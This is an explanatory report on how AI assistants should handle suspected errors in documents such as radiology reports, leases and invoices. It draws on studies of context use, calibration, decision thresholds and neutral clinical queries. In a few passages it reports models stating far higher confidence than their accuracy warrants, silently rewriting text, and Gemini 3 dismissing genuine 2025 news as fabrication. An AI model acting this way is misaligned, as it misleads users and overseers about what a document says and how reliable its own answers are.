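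Stronger models can also make little use of the documents they cite. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with a purpose-built system on scientific questions. The two models scored higher on the competition's leaderboard and were good at picking out the relevant documents. But the details of their answers mostly came from training, and they scored far lower for faithfulness to the documents than the purpose-built system, which scored 0.784 out of 1. Such an answer may well be true, but it is a poor answer for somebody who wants to know what a particular document says, and the citation makes the document appear to support it.

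Most leases and medical reports are about people and places that the model has never encountered. *MemoReason* (2026) tested how unfamiliar facts affect models by filling the same templates with real or invented facts, so that the structure and the logic of the questions stayed the same. Models did worse on the invented versions. A high score on documents about famous people and events may therefore overstate how well a model reads a private contract, where it can't rely on remembered facts.

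### Outdated knowledge

Training data stops at some date, so a model can take a true statement about later events for an error. In 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 before its general release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. When Karpathy told it the year and showed it news articles and images from 2025, it called them fabrications. It "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it", he wrote, as quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised.

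More documents could not help in this case. A reader who is certain that the year is 2024 will conclude that an article dated 2025 is fake, and will take ten such articles as evidence of a more elaborate forgery.

A similar failure affected ordinary users in January 2026. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity rejected the question's premise and suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen were probably misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

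Wired attributed the mistakes to the age of the training data, which ended in September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), by Columbia University's Tow Center, disputes this. When the centre asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so ChatGPT probably failed earlier because it did not search. Perplexity's spokesperson instead told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so used less computation on it.

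An assistant could make the same mistake with a tax rate that changed last month, a drug approved this year or a company with a new name. The keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes static facts from temporal facts, which change, and disputable facts, which depend on a point of view. A document written after a model's training is usually the better source on temporal facts. The assistant has much better grounds to object if the document gets a static fact wrong, such as the number of days in June.

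### Familiar versions

In a well-known riddle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, which takes seven crossings. If somebody changes the riddle so that the boat holds everything, one crossing is enough, but a model may recognise the opening and still give the seven-crossing answer.

The same thing happens with pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked models to count. The models averaged 17% accuracy across animals, logos, chess, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the background was apparently triggering the familiar answer. With longer reasoning, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell.

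The models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025). The paper's own tests on two open models showed that a prompt directing attention to a specific part of the image can remove the bias.

Newer models still do this sometimes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. These errors made up less than 1% of all answers, but only some of the questions had a familiar version, so the failure rate on those must be higher.

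Contracts are full of near-copies of familiar text. A standard lease might let the tenant sublet with the landlord's consent, "not to be unreasonably withheld". If the landlord negotiated those five words out, the omission is deliberate and may be the most important thing in the clause. An assistant that summarises the standard version would tell the tenant about a protection the lease does not give. The assistant should compare unusual clauses with the standard wording and report the differences. Directing the model to one clause at a time may also help, as it did with parts of images, though nobody has shown this for leases.

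### Over-editing

A model that transcribes a document should preserve its errors, since the user may need to know exactly what the document says. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested this with images of pages that contained scrambled, visually altered or random words. The models tended to rewrite some of the text. The researchers then warned the models that the document might contain such words and told them to transcribe everything exactly, without corrections. The table shows how this affected two small models on English text.

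| Model | Extra word errors on scrambled text, before and after the instruction | Word errors on clean text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.04% → 1.07% | 0.29% → 0.66% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.48% → 1.04% | 0.25% → 0.34% |

The instruction removed 30% to 50% of the extra errors but more than doubled Qwen3-VL's errors on clean text. It could cause more errors than it prevents on ordinary printed pages, which have few typing errors to preserve.

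Errors in names are especially hard to notice because a wrong name can look as natural as the right one. In *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (2025), a language model expanded the abbreviations in a handwritten Latin court record. About 6% of its words differed from a scholar's edition. The errors included the date of the memorandum and a surname, which the model changed from Elryngton to Baryngton. Some of the other differences may have been faithful expansions of text that the scholar had shortened. Modernising the spelling of an old document carries a similar risk. Changing "shewn" to "shown" in a deed makes little difference, but a surname with its spelling changed may identify a different family.

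A model that corrects speech transcripts can have the same fault even when it lowers the overall error rate. Suppose a transcript has 100 wrong words, and a model fixes 60 of them but makes 20 correct words wrong. The number of errors falls from 100 to 60, but a third of the remaining errors are new, and they probably read more smoothly than the original ones. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) found that overall error rates conceal this damage when a model corrects the text without hearing the audio, and it recommends also reporting how often a corrector breaks something that was right. The same measure would be useful for a tool that corrects grammar in contracts, where a tidier sentence can have a different legal effect.

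### Asking for errors

Bader and Meng's experiment suggested that a request to find errors implies that there are some, and a model may respond by reporting too many. The false alarms o3 raised in radiology reports are consistent with this, but every prompt in that study asked for errors, so it can't show what effect the request had.

*LUCID* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It had GPT-5-mini judge whether individual reasoning steps were correct, with and without retrieved examples in the prompt. Experts had judged 91.2% of the steps correct. Without examples, the model marked 82.5% as correct, so it reported about twice as many errors as the experts had. With examples, it marked only 56.5% as correct, reporting nearly five times as many errors as the experts. Its accuracy fell from 76.6% without examples to 55% with them, whereas marking every step correct would have scored 91.2%.

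The model was also poor at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. Without examples, it marked about 83% of steps as correct whether they were or not. Changing the prompt mostly changed how many errors it reported and did not make it better at finding them.

Neither version of the prompt told the model that errors were present, though, so the result shows only that the wording and contents of a request can strongly affect the rate of reported errors. The transcription experiment also suggests that wording matters, since a warning about possible typos made the models less accurate on text that had none. A more direct test would pair the same error-free contracts with different requests, such as "summarise this", "does this contain any mistakes?" and "find the mistakes in this", and count the false corrections. Until someone runs that test, an assistant asked to find the mistakes in a lease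 should treat "none" as an acceptable answer.

### Misreading the page

The faults described so far can occur even when the model reads the text correctly, but it may also misread a scan or photograph. If it reads a 3 on an invoice as an 8, the items will no longer add up to the total, and it may report an arithmetic error that isn't in the invoice. Its reasoning after the misreading can be sound, which makes the false claim more convincing.

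Humanity's First Exam provides the best evidence on how common such errors are in current models. Its questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants, and each model tried every question six times. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four versions four times.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 | Right on all 16, visual questions only |
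|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Only 58% of the questions had an image, so models were at least twice as likely to get those wrong as the rest. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Errors this small are dangerous in a document because a date that is off by one day looks normal.

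A larger thinking budget raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for getting all 16 answers right from 55% to 98% on mathematical and procedural questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. If a model has misread a digit, thinking for longer will rarely correct the mistake.

These figures don't give the rate at which models misread leases or lab results. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and most of the images were AI-generated rather than scanned pages. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classified the causes of the errors, though Gemini 4 Carbon independently put the visual share at 72%. The best models made fewer mistakes overall than a single person, who got 91% of the original questions right. But people did best on the visual questions, where models did worst. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses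 in models, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, including some on reading text.

Rereading the page is a sensible first check, but these results show that it can miss errors. About half of the shortfall on the 16-answer measure came from questions that a model got wrong on some tries and right on others, which a second look could expose. The other half came from questions that it got wrong every time. A second model's reading may not be independent either. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. If a suspected error depends on one blurred digit, the user can settle it much more reliably by looking at the original.

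### Reducing one fault without increasing the other

The simplest remedies adjust how much a model relies on the document rather than on its own knowledge. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a "strict" prompt, which told it to rely only on the passage, and a "loose" one, which let it use its judgement. GPT-4 followed the passage less often with the loose prompt, especially when it was confident in its own answer. Such an instruction can suit a task, but it doesn't identify which documents are wrong.

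Models may override a document even when clearly told to trust it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that when models graded answers against a supplied answer key, their own knowledge led them to grade wrongly if it conflicted with the key.

Wu and colleagues also tried an automatic correction. They compared how confident the model was in its answer with and without the passage, relative to its usual confidence in each condition, and used whichever answer ranked higher. GPT-4o then adopted an altered value about 21% of the time instead of 61%. But it also kept its own wrong answer 17% of the time instead of 4%. (The paper's summary figures are half of these, evidently because they are shares of both kinds of question together.)

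On the test, which gives both kinds equal weight, the correction raised accuracy from 62% to 75%. With a reliable reference work, the same correction would make GPT-4o less accurate. Suppose the work is right in 100 out of every 101 disagreements, roughly as in the earlier example. Without the correction, GPT-4o would choose the wrong source about five times. With it, GPT-4o would do so about 17 times, nearly always by overriding correct text.

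Adding four more passages on related subjects had a similar effect. GPT-4o adopted altered values 38% of the time instead of 58%, and its use of correct passages fell only slightly, from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus adopted altered values 24% of the time instead of 29%, but it followed correct passages only 78% of the time instead of 90%.

Search tools are a better remedy for outdated knowledge, as the Gemini 3 and Maduro cases show, provided the system uses them. But they can't settle questions such as which kidney a radiologist meant, and they bring in new text that may be false. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search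 results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims even after it had published corrections.

Greater capability can reduce both faults, but not always. In ClashEval, Claude Opus adopted altered values half as often as GPT-4o and was no more likely to reject correct ones, so it was better at telling them apart. Misreading has also become rarer, and Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than Fable 5.1 on every measure in the table. But a model that knows more can answer from memory more often when it should be reading, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did with scientific papers. Training can make this worse. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) examined a method in which a model learns from a stronger model's feedback on the answers it writes. The trained models answered better but responded less to changes in a document's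 crucial evidence, so a test that counts only right answers would have shown an improvement.

Much of the trade-off comes from making the model choose a single answer. An assistant that reads 45 mg in a leaflet but remembers 30 mg can report the leaflet's figure and add that other sources give a lower one. The user then has the correct dose if the leaflet is right and a warning if it is wrong. The drawback is that the warning is unnecessary whenever the leaflet is right, which will be most of the time with reliable documents.

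## How sure to be before asking, warning or correcting

An assistant that doubts a passage can use it as written, correct it without telling the user, or leave it unchanged and raise the doubt. One can make a good case for each as a general policy.

### Three policies

One reason to use the text as written is that its author knows things the assistant doesn't. A radiologist has seen the images and the parties to a lease know what they agreed, while the assistant has only the page. Another reason is that most passages that look odd are correct. The user also has the source, so an assistant that reproduces it faithfully hides nothing and adds no errors of its own.

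The first premise is weaker than it looks, because a slip or a copying error can make a document wrong even when its author knows the right answer. The last premise fails if the user asked for a summary to avoid reading the source, or if a letter the assistant writes goes to somebody who never sees the source.

The argument for silently correcting typing errors is that pointing out each one wastes the user's time if the assistant can work out the meaning. Someone who asks what a radiology report says usually wants to know what the radiologist meant. But if the assistant gets the meaning wrong, the user has no way to notice. Some users also want the exact words, for example in a transcript, a quotation or a contract.

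Raising a doubt makes sense because the user, or somebody the user can call, often knows something the assistant doesn't. One sentence takes little time to read, and the original text stays intact if the doubt was mistaken. These reasons hold for a single doubt, but a user who gets thirty will start skipping them. A false alarm also does a frightened patient more harm than the lost reading time, and sometimes nobody is there to read the warning.

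Suppose a user wants a thank-you letter to a doctor whose name appears three times in their emails as "Hughes" and once as "Hughs". The assistant should write "Hughes" without mentioning the discrepancy. But if the two spellings are on a birth certificate and a passport form, the assistant should tell the user, because the authorities may require the documents to match.

A discharge summary might list 50 mg of a drug that the patient has taken at 5 mg for years. The doctor may have raised the dose, or "5.0" may have lost its decimal point, and the patient can't tell which from reading the summary. If the assistant silently changed the figure to 5 mg, it might undo a deliberate change of treatment. If it raised the doubt instead, the patient would only need to phone a pharmacist to check.

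The first policy is best for an odd but agreed contract term, such as a rent of one peppercorn a year. The term is binding as it stands, so a warning that it looks like a mistake would be a false alarm, though a user who has never met such a rent might like an explanation.

In the kidney case, an assistant that uses the impression as written tells the surgeon "right". Changing it to "left" without saying so is risky, because the radiologist may have copied one finding from the other and the patient may have a mass on each side. Only the third policy refers the question to someone who can look at the scan.

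Raising the doubt is therefore the best default for documents that matter, provided the assistant doesn't do it too often. To avoid that, the assistant needs some idea of how likely an error must be before it is worth mentioning.

### When a warning is worth giving

Let p be the probability that a passage contains an error, B the benefit of catching that error, and C the cost of a false alarm. A warning gains B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so it pays if

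p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If catching an error is worth nine false alarms, the assistant should warn when it puts the chance of an error above 10%. If catching it is worth 99, the threshold is 1%. So an assistant can think a text is probably right and still have good reason to warn about it.

*The threshold model revisited* explains that doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a disease that a patient may not have. The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. The same doctor wants to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

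In the o3 study, Kim and colleagues' best pipeline raised 14 correct flags and 74 false ones. Those flags were worth having if the benefit of one catch was more than about 5.3 times the harm of one false alarm. That estimate is rough because it rests on only 14 errors, and the study's confidence interval puts the break-even ratio anywhere from 3 to 10. The researchers priced a radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute. If a false alarm takes one minute, a catch has to be worth about $25, which is very little for an error that could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side of the body. Half of the 18 errors they found, these 14 and four in two other sets of reports, concerned a location.

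A false alarm probably does more harm than wasting a minute, though. Kim and colleagues warn that radiologists who get too many false alarms start to ignore the real ones, so later false alarms do more harm than the first.

Silent correction would have changed 74 sound reports to fix at most 14, and perhaps fewer, since a model can spot a real error and still choose the wrong correction. A false correction is also far worse than a lost minute, because it puts a new error into a medical record. If the new error does about as much harm as the one it might have removed, B and C are equal and the threshold is 50%. A 16% chance of error is far below that threshold, though it is enough to justify warning a radiologist.

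The same calculation favors warnings much more strongly where errors are common. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published AI papers. People reviewed 316 of its flags and found that 263 marked genuine mistakes. At that rate, a warning is worthwhile even if catching a mistake does only about a fifth as much good as a false alarm does harm. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. For most of them, fewer than 10% of their clear objections to unaltered papers were judged false, although other AI models did much of the judging. An assistant that reviews a draft paper can therefore speak up much more readily than one that reads a signed scan report.

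An assistant can't reliably choose which doubts to raise by probability alone. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed probability threshold may not be the best rule if the value of acting varies for reasons other than probability. An assistant may be certain that a heading is misspelt, but the user will see the error anyway and would lose nothing by missing it. A possible wrong digit in a bank account number deserves a warning at a far lower probability, because hardly anybody would notice it and the money might be lost.

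### Different thresholds for different responses

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* explains how a program should choose between acting and asking. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was middling, and opened the calendar when it was high. Asking is best in the middle range because a needless question annoys the user less than a needless action, though a question is less useful than an action the user wanted.

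An assistant that suspects an error in a document has more options than LookOut had. It can warn the user and continue with the text as written, stop and ask, or work from a stated assumption, for example by using the corrected figure and telling the user. The penalties below are invented and assume only one plausible correction.

| Response | Cost if the text is right | Cost if the text is wrong |
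|---|---|---|
| Use the text as written | 0 | 100 |
| Warn, but use the text as written | 2 | 10 |
| Ask, and wait for an answer | 5 | 5 |
| Use the correction and say so | 20 | 3 |
| Correct silently | 100 | 0 |

The loss from a warning is 10 if the text is wrong, and the loss from a stated assumption is 20 if the text is right, because the user may overlook either note. Each response's expected loss is the sum of its losses when the text is right and when it is wrong, each multiplied by its probability. With these numbers, the assistant should use the text without comment if the chance of an error is below about 2%, warn from there to 38%, ask up to 88%, and work from a stated assumption up to 96%. Silent correction has the lowest expected loss only above 96%, where it saves the user just the moment it takes to read a note.

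Higher stakes widen the range in which the assistant should ask. If the harm from every undetected mistake were ten times as large and the harm from asking a question stayed at 5, asking would be best from about 3% to 99%. The range narrows when mistakes are easy to reverse. If the harm from a wrong stated assumption were 6 instead of 20, because the user was going to check the draft anyway, asking would never be best. The assistant would warn up to about 36% and use the stated assumption above that.

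An assistant should base a warning on how likely it is that something is wrong, but before correcting the document it must also consider how likely a particular replacement is to be right. A kidney mass recorded as four metres wide calls for a warning but no correction, because the width is clearly wrong but the intended figure is uncertain. English courts also separate the question of whether a document contains a mistake from the question of how to correct it.

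Asking is also more useful if the answer would change what the assistant does. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that considers the possible answers to a question, estimates how much better it could act after each, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a test on household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, while an assistant trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Another language model simulated the users, and real people may be less patient or less clear.

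When these simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer later, the assistant often worked out that it had no reason to ask first. This supports acting on a stated assumption, but not correcting silently, because users can't reverse a change they don't know about. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Thinking longer about an ambiguous report may just make a model overconfident in one reading.

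Before asking anyone, an assistant can often check another source, such as an earlier scan report or the previous year's lease. Doctors face a similar choice when they can order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, should treat without testing above the upper one, and should test only in between, where the test is worth its risks. Opening a second document usually takes an assistant very little effort, so it should check across a wide range of probabilities that the first document is wrong.

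An assistant shouldn't keep searching forever before it asks, though. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either search for a missing fact or ask a busy person. Each failed search lowers the agent's estimate of its chance of finding the answer, so asking eventually becomes better than searching again, even when the penalty for asking is very high. In one worked example, the agent asks immediately if the penalty is up to 1.5 units, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

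### Whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted

All these thresholds are probabilities, so they work only if the assistant's probabilities are calibrated. If a model assigns a 95% probability to every error it suspects, a rule to correct any error above 90% will lead it to "correct" every one of them.

The most direct evidence on error detection comes from older open models. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 cancer scan reports, many with an inserted contradiction between the findings and the conclusion. They asked for a verdict on each report and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The models never gave a score below 3 and chose 4 or 5 more than 99% of the time. Higher scores tended to go with better accuracy, but when nearly all the scores are at the top of the scale, they can't be used to choose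 between a warning and a correction.

The verdicts also depended on details that should not matter. When the researchers listed "inconsistent" before "consistent" in the instructions, Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 71% of sound reports, up from 16%. Much smaller models that the researchers trained on this task gave better calibrated probabilities, but the training and the test used the same kinds of inserted error.

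Different models given the same instruction can also have very different thresholds for flagging an error. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test on financial statements, Llama 4 Scout wrongly flagged 84% of the correct statements and Qwen3 flagged 74%. Claude Sonnet 4, with the same prompt, flagged none and still found all the errors in that part of the test.

Changing how sure a model must be before it flags an error helps only if the model rates an error as more likely in faulty text than in correct text. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, used pairs of clinical notes that differed in one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. Random guessing would judge both notes correctly a quarter of the time, and 13 of the 15 open models did worse. They often cited the relevant sentence but gave both notes the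 same verdict. We can't tell from yes-or-no verdicts whether these models rated an error as more likely in the faulty note, so a different threshold might not help them.

Newer models have done better on other tasks, but unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the result, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, at 0.105. Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing at random and always stating 25%. The Brier score also rewards a model for knowing the answers, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

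*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tests models on something closer to an assistant's ordinary work. Six models answered 41 questions from a folder of invented financial documents, three times each, and stated their confidence. When the folder contained only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer, averaging 98.5%, but was right 83% of the time. When Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, it averaged 94.5% and was right 95% of the time. Fable 5 became slightly overconfident when irrelevant documents were added.

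The test was small, and Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as a date written in another style. The models were therefore somewhat less overconfident than these figures suggest. Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers stated with at least 80% confidence fell from 72% to about half.

An assistant's confidence may be least reliable where a document contradicts itself. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was slightly underconfident overall, but when the information about a patient pointed both to Alzheimer's disease and to depression, its stated confidence averaged 73% and it was right 44% of the time. That result comes from only nine trials, but conflicting information prompts most doubts about a document, so somebody should repeat the test on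 a larger scale.

Too little confidence also leads to unnecessary review. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a model to work out which courses of treatment patients had received. Estimates based on the model's own confidence overstated how many errors remained. Reviewers who relied on them would have checked 84% of the patients before the estimated error rate fell below 5%, although the real rate had fallen below 5% by the time they had checked 63%.

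A badly calibrated model can still be useful if its more confident judgements are generally more likely to be right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems in geometry that it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that the researchers counted, it predicted 62% success and achieved 10%. But it solved 24% of the problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and only 7% of the rest. Spotting an error in a lease is a very different task from predicting a proof, but poor calibration has the same remedy in both. Someone can check a sample of the model's past judgements, find out how often it was right when it said 75%, and use that frequency to set the threshold.

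Models may also have better information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models had well-calibrated internal signals of accuracy, but these were almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the models' internal activity brought the two closer together. With a commercial assistant, only the developer could make that adjustment.

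### Agents that act with no person present

An agent that pays invoices or enters drug doses can't rely on a warning. If it notes in a log that a dose looks wrong and then enters the dose, the patient gets the same dose as if the agent had noticed nothing. Stating an assumption is also safe only if somebody reads it in time. The agent has to choose between acting, holding the task for a person, and taking a smaller step that it can reverse.

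*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), on software that processes legal cases, gives a simple rule for skipping human review. The system should do so only if its calibrated confidence exceeds

1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs £10 and a wrong payment costs £500, the agent should pay without review only when it is more than 98% confident that the payment is correct. Suppose its stated confidence is 98.5% but it is right 83% of the time, like GPT-5.6 Sol in Sánchez's test. Making 100 such payments without review would save the firm £1,000, but about 17 would be wrong, costing it £8,500.

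*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a safer way to set the threshold for invoices. The operator first decides what error rate it can accept among the entries that nobody reviews. It then tests the system on documents with known answers and picks a threshold that keeps the error rate within that limit, with a stated level of statistical confidence. A person reviews everything below the threshold. The guarantee holds only while new invoices resemble the tested ones, and it covers only whether the software read the invoice correctly, so a correctly read invoice can still have the wrong total.

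The agent should also raise its doubt early. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that handing a task to a person is most useful before an irreversible step, and may become less useful as side effects build up. For example, an agent that checks an invoice only after paying it may not be able to get the money back.

Sometimes part of the task is safe under every plausible reading. If an invoice's items add up to £950 but its total is £905, and those are the only two possible amounts, the agent can pay £905 and ask about the other £45. At worst the supplier is still owed £45, which is easier to fix than an overpayment. An invoice with unexpected new bank details has no safe part, because even a small payment could go to the wrong person, so the agent should hold the whole payment.

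A doubtful dose is harder to handle. Entering 5 mg in place of 50 mg is not always the cautious choice, since too little of a drug can also do harm, and an agent has no authority to rewrite a doctor's order. It should hold the entry and contact the prescriber or a pharmacist. But holding the entry delays treatment, and an hour's delay may hardly matter for a cholesterol tablet but could be dangerous for a drug that stops seizures. So before the hospital switches the agent on, it has to decide who will answer these questions, how quickly, and what the agent should do if nobody replies.

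## How to tell the user about a suspected error

The user needs to be able to check a suspected error, and will often have to explain it to someone else, such as a receptionist in a radiology department. The assistant should therefore start by quoting the exact words in doubt and saying where they appear in the document. The user can then also catch any misreading by the assistant by comparing the quotation with the page. Next, the assistant should explain what the words conflict with, which readings would explain the conflict, and how likely an error is. It should also state which reading it used in its own work and who can settle the question.

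| Part of the flag | Kidney report | Solar farm lease in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Words and place | "Right kidney", in the impression | The rent formula, which multiplies last year's rent by all the inflation since 2013 |
| Conflict | "Left kidney", twice in the findings | A phrase elsewhere in the lease about reflecting the cost of living |
| Possible readings | A slip in either section, or a mass in each kidney | A drafting mistake, or an unusual rent that both sides wanted |
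| Likelihood | Something is almost certainly wrong or missing, but either side could be correct | Very probably a mistake, with one clear correction |
| Reading used | Neither, so the letter leaves the side open | Both, giving £27,461 and £17,532 |
| Who can settle it | The radiologist, from the images | The landlord and tenant together, or a court |

The likelihood of an error is hard to word because the assistant has to convey two judgements, whether something is wrong and which of the conflicting statements is correct. "The impression is probably wrong" doesn't separate them. A percentage may not help much, since models' stated confidence is often badly calibrated. The reason for the doubt is more useful to the user. For example, the assistant could say that a radiology report's findings name the left kidney twice, but in identical phrases that the radiologist may have copied.

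### Three messages about the kidney

An overconfident assistant might send the referral letter with this message:

> The radiologist made a mistake in the impression. The mass is in the left kidney, so I have corrected this in the letter.

The assistant doesn't know either of these things. Transcription software may have changed the radiologist's word, the findings may be wrong instead, or the patient may have a mass on each side. The user has no quotation to check and no reason to call anybody. The user at least knows about the change, but the surgeon receives a letter that names the left kidney and doesn't mention the conflict.

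A vague message has the opposite fault:

> Please note that this report may contain inconsistencies. Always confirm medical details with your healthcare provider.

This message would be just as true of a report with no errors. The user doesn't learn that the doubt concerns the kidney, or which side the letter names, and will probably skip the message.

A good message is longer than either, but the user can act on its first sentence alone:

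> Could you ask the radiology department which kidney has the mass before you send this letter? The findings section has "left kidney" twice, but the impression has "right kidney". One of these may be a slip, or there may be a mass in each kidney. I can't tell which from the report. In the letter, I have left the side blank and quoted both passages.

In the message, the assistant blames nobody and keeps what is on the page separate from what it has inferred. The blank matters because the letter may reach the surgeon without the message. If the radiology department is slow to answer and the user sends the letter anyway, the surgeon will still see both passages.

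### Questions that suggest their own answer

US hospitals have detailed rules for asking doctors about unclear records, partly because the answers affect what insurers pay. The staff who review records and assign billing codes send doctors these questions, called "queries". According to Coding Clinic Advisor (2018), a query should produce a record that better reflects the practitioner's intent, which is close to the author's meaning. The current rules are in *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice (2026 Update)* (2026), by AHIMA and ACDIS, two professional associations for people who manage health records.

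Under these rules, a query must not lead the doctor towards an answer. Staff must cite the evidence and where it appears in the record, without interpreting it. For example, they can mention a heart rate of 120 but can't call it "tachycardia", the medical term for a fast heart rate, if the record doesn't. The title must also be neutral, such as "respiratory status" rather than "acute hypoxic respiratory failure". If the query offers a choice of answers, the record must support each one, none may be in bold, and the doctor must be able to give a different answer. Staff may not mention the effect on payment.

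AAPC, a US association of medical coders, gives an example in which a pathologist reported kidney cancer but the treating doctor's notes mentioned only a mass. The leading version of the query asked the doctor to sign a statement agreeing with the cancer diagnosis. The corrected version described both documents, asked whether the doctor agreed with the pathologist, and offered the answers "yes", "no", "clinically undetermined" and "other".

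A leading question can create a false record because a busy doctor may sign whatever is in front of her. Her answer then counts as her own clinical judgement, and later readers may never see the question that prompted it. Leading questions can also change what people remember. In 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash, then asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. A week later, 32% of the "smashed" group remembered seeing broken glass that wasn't in the film, compared with 14% of the "hit" group.

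"Did you mean left?" is a leading question. It will usually expose a slip, but a radiologist who has forgotten the scan may simply agree, and neither "yes" nor "no" fits a patient with two masses. The assistant could draft a neutral question for the user to send:

> The March 3 abdominal CT report gives the location of the kidney mass as "left kidney" twice in the findings and "right kidney" in the impression. Could you please check the images and clarify whether the mass is in the left kidney, the right kidney, both, or another location (please specify)?

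AHIMA and ACDIS say staff can ask the radiologist about the side or location of a lesion. They also accept that not every discrepancy needs a query, for instance when the answer would not clarify the patient's condition. Queries a language model generates must meet the same standards, and the hospital remains responsible for them.

The ban on interpretation suits a question to a doctor, who knows what a heart rate of 120 means, but a patient may need an explanation of why a discrepancy matters. The assistant can explain this to the user and still keep the question to the author neutral.

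### What pharmacists and editors do

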